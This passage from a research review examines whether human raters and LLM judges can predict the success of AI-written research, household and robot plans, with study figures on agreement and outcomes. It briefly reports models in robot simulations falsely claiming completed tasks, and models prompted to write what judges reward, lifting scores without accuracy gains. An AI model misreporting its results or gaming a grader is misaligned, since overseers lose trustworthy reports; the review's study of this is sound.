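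The reversed ranking is much less certain. If all 181 reviews count separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on every measure in the table except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, and their scores depended on the same results. When each idea counts once, none of the final differences is significant.

The AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than those of the human ideas, from a lead of 1.17 points before the ideas were carried out to a deficit of 0.66 afterward. This is good evidence that the AI ideas lost most or all of their lead, but not good evidence that they ended up worse.

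### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Early reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an idea would be exciting enough to publish "if the experiments show significant improvements". Once there were results, almost all reviewers took them into account. They also pointed out missing comparisons with existing methods and heavy computing requirements, and questioned whether a method would work elsewhere. Early reviewers had almost entirely overlooked these problems.

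Researchers found other problems when they carried out the ideas. One AI idea required a set of ethical dilemmas that did not exist. Another proposed having native speakers judge a model's answers, which an early reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, but when Si and colleagues excluded those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas.

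### Early scores as predictions

Early scores correlated only weakly with late ones, so they were a poor guide to how the ideas would rank. For effectiveness, the correlation was 0.17 among the AI ideas and 0.02 among the human ones. For excitement among the AI ideas, it was −0.32, meaning that ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting later. The fall in the average would not by itself have made the early scores useless, since the ranking would have stayed the same if every idea had lost two points.

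These correlations are very imprecise. The 95% interval around 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and a study of 24 ideas can reliably detect only correlations of about 0.55 or more. Early scores may have had some predictive value that the study was too small to find.

Experts also did badly on a simpler task. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took 45 pairs of ideas from published papers and asked experts which idea in each pair had performed better. Five experts judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%), about the same as guessing.

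Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues point out that this is similar to agreement among conference reviewers. But each expert's own vote counts toward the majority, so even five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

The descriptions did contain useful clues. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it consult older papers. It then chose correctly for 77% of 1,585 new pairs, but for only 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs.

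### What carries over to household plans

Raters of household plans probably assume, as the early reviewers did, that whatever a plan leaves open will turn out well. If a plan calls for a dataset that doesn't exist or a cup that isn't in the cupboard, the text looks fine until somebody tries to get the missing item.

The drop would probably not be the same size for household plans. Nobody knew whether the new prompting methods would beat the old ones, whereas people already know that a task like making coffee can be done. A household plan is more likely to fail because of a missing step or something unexpected in the kitchen, and a careful reader can catch some of these problems in advance.

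The people who carried out the research ideas made about three changes to each, such as replacing an unsuitable dataset. A robot that follows its instructions literally would not make such repairs, so the gap between a plan's rating and its result could be larger for robots.

Reviewers overestimated how effective the AI ideas would be, but their estimates for the human ideas were about right on average. People who rate AI and human plans may make the same mistake, and hiding who wrote each plan won't correct it if the cause is the way the plans are written. Researchers would have to carry out both kinds of plan to find out whether raters make this mistake.

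### Crowd trust and actual results

The closest test with crowd raters is the study of everyday errands by He and colleagues. In one group, 63 people could change neither the plan nor what the assistant did with it, so their trust can be compared directly with the outcome. The trust figures below are calculated from the published results:

| Task | Trusted the plan | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
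| Two currency exchanges | 89% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | 79% | 78% |
| Television repair | 90% | 44% |
| Weekday alarm | 94% | 95% |
| Return flights | 87% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted a plan 87% of the time, but only 54% of the runs succeeded. Success varied widely between tasks while trust hardly varied, so nobody could have used people's answers to identify the plans that would fail.

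Seeing the plan carried out helped, but less than one might expect. The assistant never completed the second currency exchange, yet 52% of people still said afterwards they trusted the execution to give a correct outcome.

The researchers' own quality ratings predicted results better, with a correlation of 0.40. Most of this correlation probably came from the currency plan, which almost always failed. Plans rated 1 or 2 out of 5 succeeded 1.8% of the time, plans rated 3 or 4 succeeded 59% of the time, and plans rated 5 succeeded 67% of the time. In the 235 cases where a top-rated plan failed, the assistant had usually filled in a detail wrongly or failed to produce a valid action.

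In *GuideFetch* (2026), a language model wrote 180 plans for simulated robot dogs that assist people. All 180 passed an automatic check and matched the reference plans, but only about 80% of the missions succeeded. Even a perfect judge of plans could not have predicted all of these failures.

Researchers also need to check the result themselves instead of asking the agent. In the robot simulations in *From Language to Action* (2026), language models sometimes reported that they had completed a task when the simulator showed that they had failed.

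### When the agent does not follow the plan

A plan's rating may also fail to predict the result because the agent doesn't follow the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three language models write plans and then act on them. The agents chose each action after seeing the result of the last, and were free to depart from the plan. A program counted a plan as followed if the agent's actions matched all its checkable steps in the right order, even if the agent also took other actions.

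In ALFWorld, a simulated home, the agents kept 22% to 27% of their plans, depending on the model. Across all four sets of tasks, which also covered websites and software bugs, they kept 12% to 68%. Agents kept longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven.

These percentages depend on what counts as keeping a plan, and people disagree about that. Two annotators each read 100 ALFWorld runs and judged whether the agent had kept the plan's structure. They agreed on 71% of the runs, with a kappa of 0.35. Chance alone would have produced about 55% agreement. The program agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

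It can be hard to judge whether an agent followed its plan. In one example, an agent planned to find a pillow, put it on the sofa, then look for a second pillow and put it there too. The agent found both pillows on the same armchair and moved them one at a time, so it didn't need to look for the second. A strict annotator could say that the agent skipped a step, while a lenient one could say that it did exactly what it had planned.

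Annotators agree much more on narrower questions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 attempts by AI agents to fix software bugs. The agents' standard instructions were to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix it, and check the fix. Two of the researchers labelled 320 single actions by stage, and their labels matched a program's almost perfectly (kappa 0.99). The sample was easy because it contained only the first action from each stage and none that fell outside the plan.

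Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. For two of the four models Liu and colleagues tested, successful attempts followed the plan significantly more closely than failed ones. GPT-5 mini's successful attempts followed it slightly less closely, probably because the model skipped the reproduction test on easier bugs. All four models fixed fewer bugs overall without a plan, but each fixed between 11 and 34 that it had failed to fix with one. Many of these successes were luck, since only 4 to 16 per model remained after the researchers repeated the runs. In those they inspected, the agent following the plan had written a faulty test and kept trying to pass it.

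Liu and colleagues found that agents generally did worse with a plan that left out a stage than with no plan. A rater who overlooks a missing step may therefore approve a plan that makes the agent less likely to succeed.

Agents with equally good plans can get different results if they handle those plans differently. Oota and colleagues had a language model score ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3. With DeepSeek-V4, plans averaged 2.84 both for the ordinary agent and for one that had to work through its plan step by step, revising the rest as it went. The ordinary agent completed 48% of the tasks, and the step-by-step agent completed 64%. Within each type of agent, the correlation between a plan's score and its success never exceeded 0.18. Average scores were mostly close to the maximum, which left little room for a stronger correlation.

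A direct test for household plans would record the raters' verdicts, the agent's actions and the final state of the home. It would need about 85 plans for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts and outcomes. It would also need several runs of each plan, since the same television repair plan worked in only 44% of the runs by He and colleagues. It would be better to make the agent follow every plan to the end, or to the first step it cannot perform, than to look only at runs where the agent kept to its plan. Agents may abandon a plan just when it starts to go wrong, so leaving out those runs would test the raters unfairly.

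## Using language models as judges in place of raters

Reading thousands of plans takes people a long time, so many researchers now use a language model to grade them. This LLM judge receives the task, the plan and some criteria, and returns a verdict. To check the judge, researchers ask people to grade a sample of the same plans and compare the verdicts. This shows how closely the judge matches people, but not whether the verdicts are correct.

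### How a judge grades a plan

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, tested how well language models turn a research idea into a research plan. They took ideas from the abstracts of recent machine-learning papers. A language model summarised each full paper as a reference plan, then turned the plan into yes/no criteria that any good plan for the idea should meet.

One idea was to measure whether "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, also make its answers less useful. GPT-5 wrote a plan, and the judge answered questions such as these:

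| Question, shortened | What the plan proposed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does it define a measure of usefulness after a jailbreak? | Accuracy among the answers the model did not refuse | Yes |
| Does it study whether harder tasks suffer more? | An optional test of whether multi-step reasoning suffers more | No |
| Does it address possible misuse? | Releasing the attack code in a restricted form | Yes |

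The judge grades the plan one section at a time. The plan's score is the average of the shares of "yes" answers in its five sections. Since the questions come from a published study, a high score means that the plan covers much of what the original researchers did, not that the research would succeed. Yes/no questions also leave room for interpretation. In the second verdict, a more generous grader might have said yes, because tasks with many steps are usually harder.

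To check the judges, two people independently graded 30 plans. They agreed on 88.4% of the answers (kappa 0.768), and a third person settled the rest. Five models then graded the same plans:

| Judge | "Yes" answers that were right | Satisfied criteria it recognised | F1 | Cost per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 96% | 0.937 | $0.17 |
| o4-mini | 86% | 92% | 0.887 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74% | 97% | 0.837 | $0.07 |
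| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 88% | 0.821 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 91% | 0.819 | $0.07 |

F1 combines the first two columns into one number, which is 1 for a perfect judge. GPT-5 did best, but Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues used the cheaper o4-mini for their main results.

All five judges were too lenient, giving a wrong yes more often than a wrong no. The published averages imply that people answered yes to about 44% of the questions, o4-mini to about 47% and GPT-5-mini to about 58%. A researcher who switched from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini could therefore see scores rise by about 11 points without any change in the plans.

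o4-mini's accuracy of 89.6% measures agreement with the final answers, so it should be compared with how often each person matched those answers, not with the 88.4% agreement between the two people. When the two people disagreed on a yes/no question, the final answer had to match one of them, so each person matched about 94% of the final answers on average. By that standard, GPT-5 was about as good as a person and o4-mini was somewhat worse, although the comparison favours the people because their own answers helped determine the final ones.

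### Agreement on detailed criteria

Heydari, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent*, built a judge to grade plans for analysing fitness-tracker data. For a user's question such as "Am I getting more fit recently?", a plan sets out which measurements to compare, over what period and with which statistics. Ten data scientists spent 47 hours grading 141 plans against a 26-item rubric, with two to four graders per plan. They agreed with one another on 80.2% of the answers.

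The researchers used the ratings for 75 user questions to develop a judge based on Gemini 2.0 Flash and tested it on 25 others. The judge's total scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.838 with the experts' scores. This is high, but it can't be compared directly with the 80.2%, which describes answers to individual items. A judge that is too strict on one item and too lenient on another can still give the right total.

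The judge, which was based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, gave that model's own plans a score of only 5.3% for checking whether there was enough data to answer the question. A model that omits a step when it writes a plan may therefore still detect that the step is missing if the rubric includes it.

### Choosing the better of two plans

Agreement was much lower when people had to say which of two robot plans was better overall. Park, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Making VLMs More Robot-Friendly*, developed SelfReVision, in which a small model that can read images criticises and rewrites its own plan. They used GPT-4o as the judge and included a sample plan for fetching a snack in its instructions. The plan ends when the robot takes a grape from the fridge. In the sample verdict, it scores 2 out of 5 for completeness, because the robot doesn't bring the food to the person, but 3 out of 5 overall.

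To check GPT-4o, three people compared 30 pairs of plans, each shown with an image of the setting. For every criterion they chose one plan or called it a tie. GPT-4o judged the same pairs three times. The table gives the average agreement as a Brennan–Prediger coefficient, which corrects for chance by assuming that all three answers are equally likely:

| Criterion | Between people | Between people and GPT-4o | Between GPT-4o's own runs |
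|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the request | 0.750 | 0.600 | 0.900 |
| Order of steps | 0.475 | 0.450 | 0.950 |
| Completeness | 0.425 | 0.558 | 0.850 |
| Fit with the image | 0.575 | 0.567 | 0.800 |
| Overall winner | 0.250 | 0.442 | 0.950 |

The paper's main text gives only one figure, 0.52, which is the average of the middle column. The average between people is 0.50. For the overall winner, two people gave the same answer about half the time (a value of 0.250), while GPT-4o and a person did so about 63% of the time.

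Agreeing with individual people more than they agree with each other does not make GPT-4o a better judge than they are. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, but a judge that sides with the majority agrees with two of the three people. The judge therefore has the higher agreement rate even if the majority is wrong.

The figures for agreement between people also need some caution. Park and colleagues report that all three people gave the same answer about coverage for 60% of the pairs. Even if two of the three had agreed on all the remaining pairs, raw agreement between any two people would have averaged at most 73%, which is too low to produce a coefficient of 0.750.

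In the study, GPT-4o preferred the revised plans of one model, Gemma 12B, to its original plans by about 80% to 10%. The study also tested the model's plans on different tasks, in a simulator where a robot had to arrange blocks into shapes such as a smiley face. The revised plans succeeded 45% of the time with six blocks and 39% with eight, compared with 16% and 14% for the original plans. The judge's preference was consistent with these results, but the plans a judge usually prefers may still fail more often than they succeed.

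### Judging plans for experiments

Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had ten language models plan simulated chemistry experiments. Each model had five rounds of experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms explained a reaction. Two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored the models' written reasoning from 0 to 2. Two researchers with chemistry expertise, both from the authors' laboratory, independently scored 60 of the same pieces of reasoning on two of the criteria. These are the rank correlations:

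| Criterion | Between experts | Each expert with the judges |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts what each mechanism would produce | 0.651 | 0.590 and 0.723 |
| Chooses an experiment that tests the difference | 0.727 | 0.407 and 0.535 |

The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on predictions, but apparently less well on the choice of experiment, which is closer to judging whether a plan would work. The intervals around these correlations overlap, so 60 pieces of reasoning are too few to be sure of the difference. The sample also included no experiment that both judges scored 0, so the study provides little evidence about whether they can recognise a bad one.

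Yet across the ten models, the judges' average score for choosing experiments had a rank correlation of 0.92 (95% interval 0.62 to 1.00) with how often the model identified the right mechanism. A judge can therefore be useful for ranking models even when its verdicts on individual plans are unreliable, because many of its errors average out.

That ranking may not hold once researchers write prompts to improve the scores. Kuroki and colleagues told nine of the models to work through the reasoning steps that the judges were grading. The models wrote what the judges were looking for, and average scores for prediction rose for all nine. Changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 4.5, and none was clearly different from zero.

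### How a judge inherits the raters' mistake

None of these four validations tested whether the judge detects missing steps that people tend to overlook. If researchers adjust a judge until it matches such people, it will miss those steps too. A judge that has never seen any ratings may also miss them, because it was trained on text whose writers left out obvious steps.

Suppose there are 100 household plans. Fifty are sound, 30 are obviously bad, and 20 read well but never open the fridge. The table shows how many plans a panel of raters and two judges accept:

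| Plans | Raters | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sound | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| 30 obviously bad | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 with the fridge closed | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement with raters | – | 90% | 82% |
| Correct verdicts | 82% | 72% | 100% |

Judge A agrees with the raters on 90 of the 100 plans: 46 sound ones, 26 obviously bad ones and 18 that leave the fridge closed. Its kappa with them is 0.77, about the same as between the two people who graded the research plans. But it wrongly accepts every plan that leaves the fridge closed. Judge B makes no mistakes and has lower agreement with the raters, so a researcher who chose the judge with the higher agreement would pick the worse one.

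Replacing raters with the judge also removes the disagreement that can alert researchers to a bad plan. If one rater in five notices the closed fridge, a researcher can see the four-to-one vote and look at the plan again. Judge A would accept the plan every time, so three runs would look like a unanimous panel. Using several different models may help less than it seems, since Kohli found that their errors were strongly correlated.

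Testing the judge on deliberately broken plans, as with raters, would show immediately that Judge A fails.

### Cheaper and more consistent

Supporters of LLM judges can reply that people make these mistakes too, and they are right that LLM judges are faster and cost less. The data scientists in the health study needed about eight minutes for each set of ratings, while the most expensive judge in *Idea2Plan* cost 17 cents per plan. A researcher could spend the money saved on carrying out some of the plans.

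Consistency is less certain. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 results three times. The measured success rate varied by about 7 percentage points on average across seven sets of problems, and by 12 points on a set about arranging meetings. It varied even though the judge could compare each plan with a reference answer. La Malfa and colleagues warn that a judge that can't solve a task may not recognise a correct solution. GPT-5-mini solved only 24% of the meeting problems itself, while GPT-5.4 solved 85%.

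A judge that gives consistent scores may still be wrong. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small models gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% and 92.3% of answers, but the correlations between their scores and people's were only 0.275 and 0.340.

Still, consistent mistakes are easier to correct for than changing ones. Judge A accepts 92% of the sound plans and 48% of the others, so the correction for raters' mistakes turns its 70% approval score into (70 − 48) / (92 − 48), or 50%, the true share of sound plans. A researcher would have to measure both rates again for a new panel of raters. However, the correction does not identify which plans are bad, and if all of the next model's bad plans left the fridge closed, Judge A would accept every one.

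### Replacing raters, screening plans or working with a validator

Replacing raters with a language model judge makes most sense for comparing planning methods on detailed written criteria, after people have checked a sample. The research-plan and health studies support this use, as does the link between scores and accuracy in the chemistry experiments. The evidence is much weaker for simply asking a judge whether a household plan would work.

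A judge could also screen plans so that people read only some of them. The *Idea2Plan* results suggest that people should concentrate on the plans the judge accepts, since about 26% of GPT-5-mini's "yes" answers were wrong, compared with an estimated 3% of its "no" answers. All 20 closed-fridge errors are in the 70 plans Judge A accepts, so people who checked only the 30 rejected plans would see none of them. People who checked the accepted plans would probably miss most of these errors too, unless they had a list of preconditions or knew the robot well.

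In the chemistry study, both judges gave full marks to 21 of the chosen experiments, and each expert gave those an average of 1.95 out of 2. People might therefore save time by concentrating on plans that at least one judge gives less than full marks, but this would again let through any flaw that both judges overlook.

Pairing a judge with a plan validator addresses errors like taking food from a closed fridge more directly. The validator checks whether the robot can perform each step, and the judge decides whether the result counts as breakfast. The closest evidence comes from La Malfa and colleagues, who used formal tools to produce plans rather than grade them. GPT-5.4 translated each problem into a formal description, and a conventional planning program solved it. Success rates rose from 7–49% to 90–100% across four sets of PlanBench problems, but changed by no more than 4 percentage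 points on calendar, meeting and travel problems.

If a language model writes the formal description and omits the rule that the fridge must be open before the robot can take out the milk, the validator will accept the same bad plan that the raters and Judge A accepted. Someone who knows the kitchen and the robot therefore has to check the rules, but only once, because the same rules apply to every plan.
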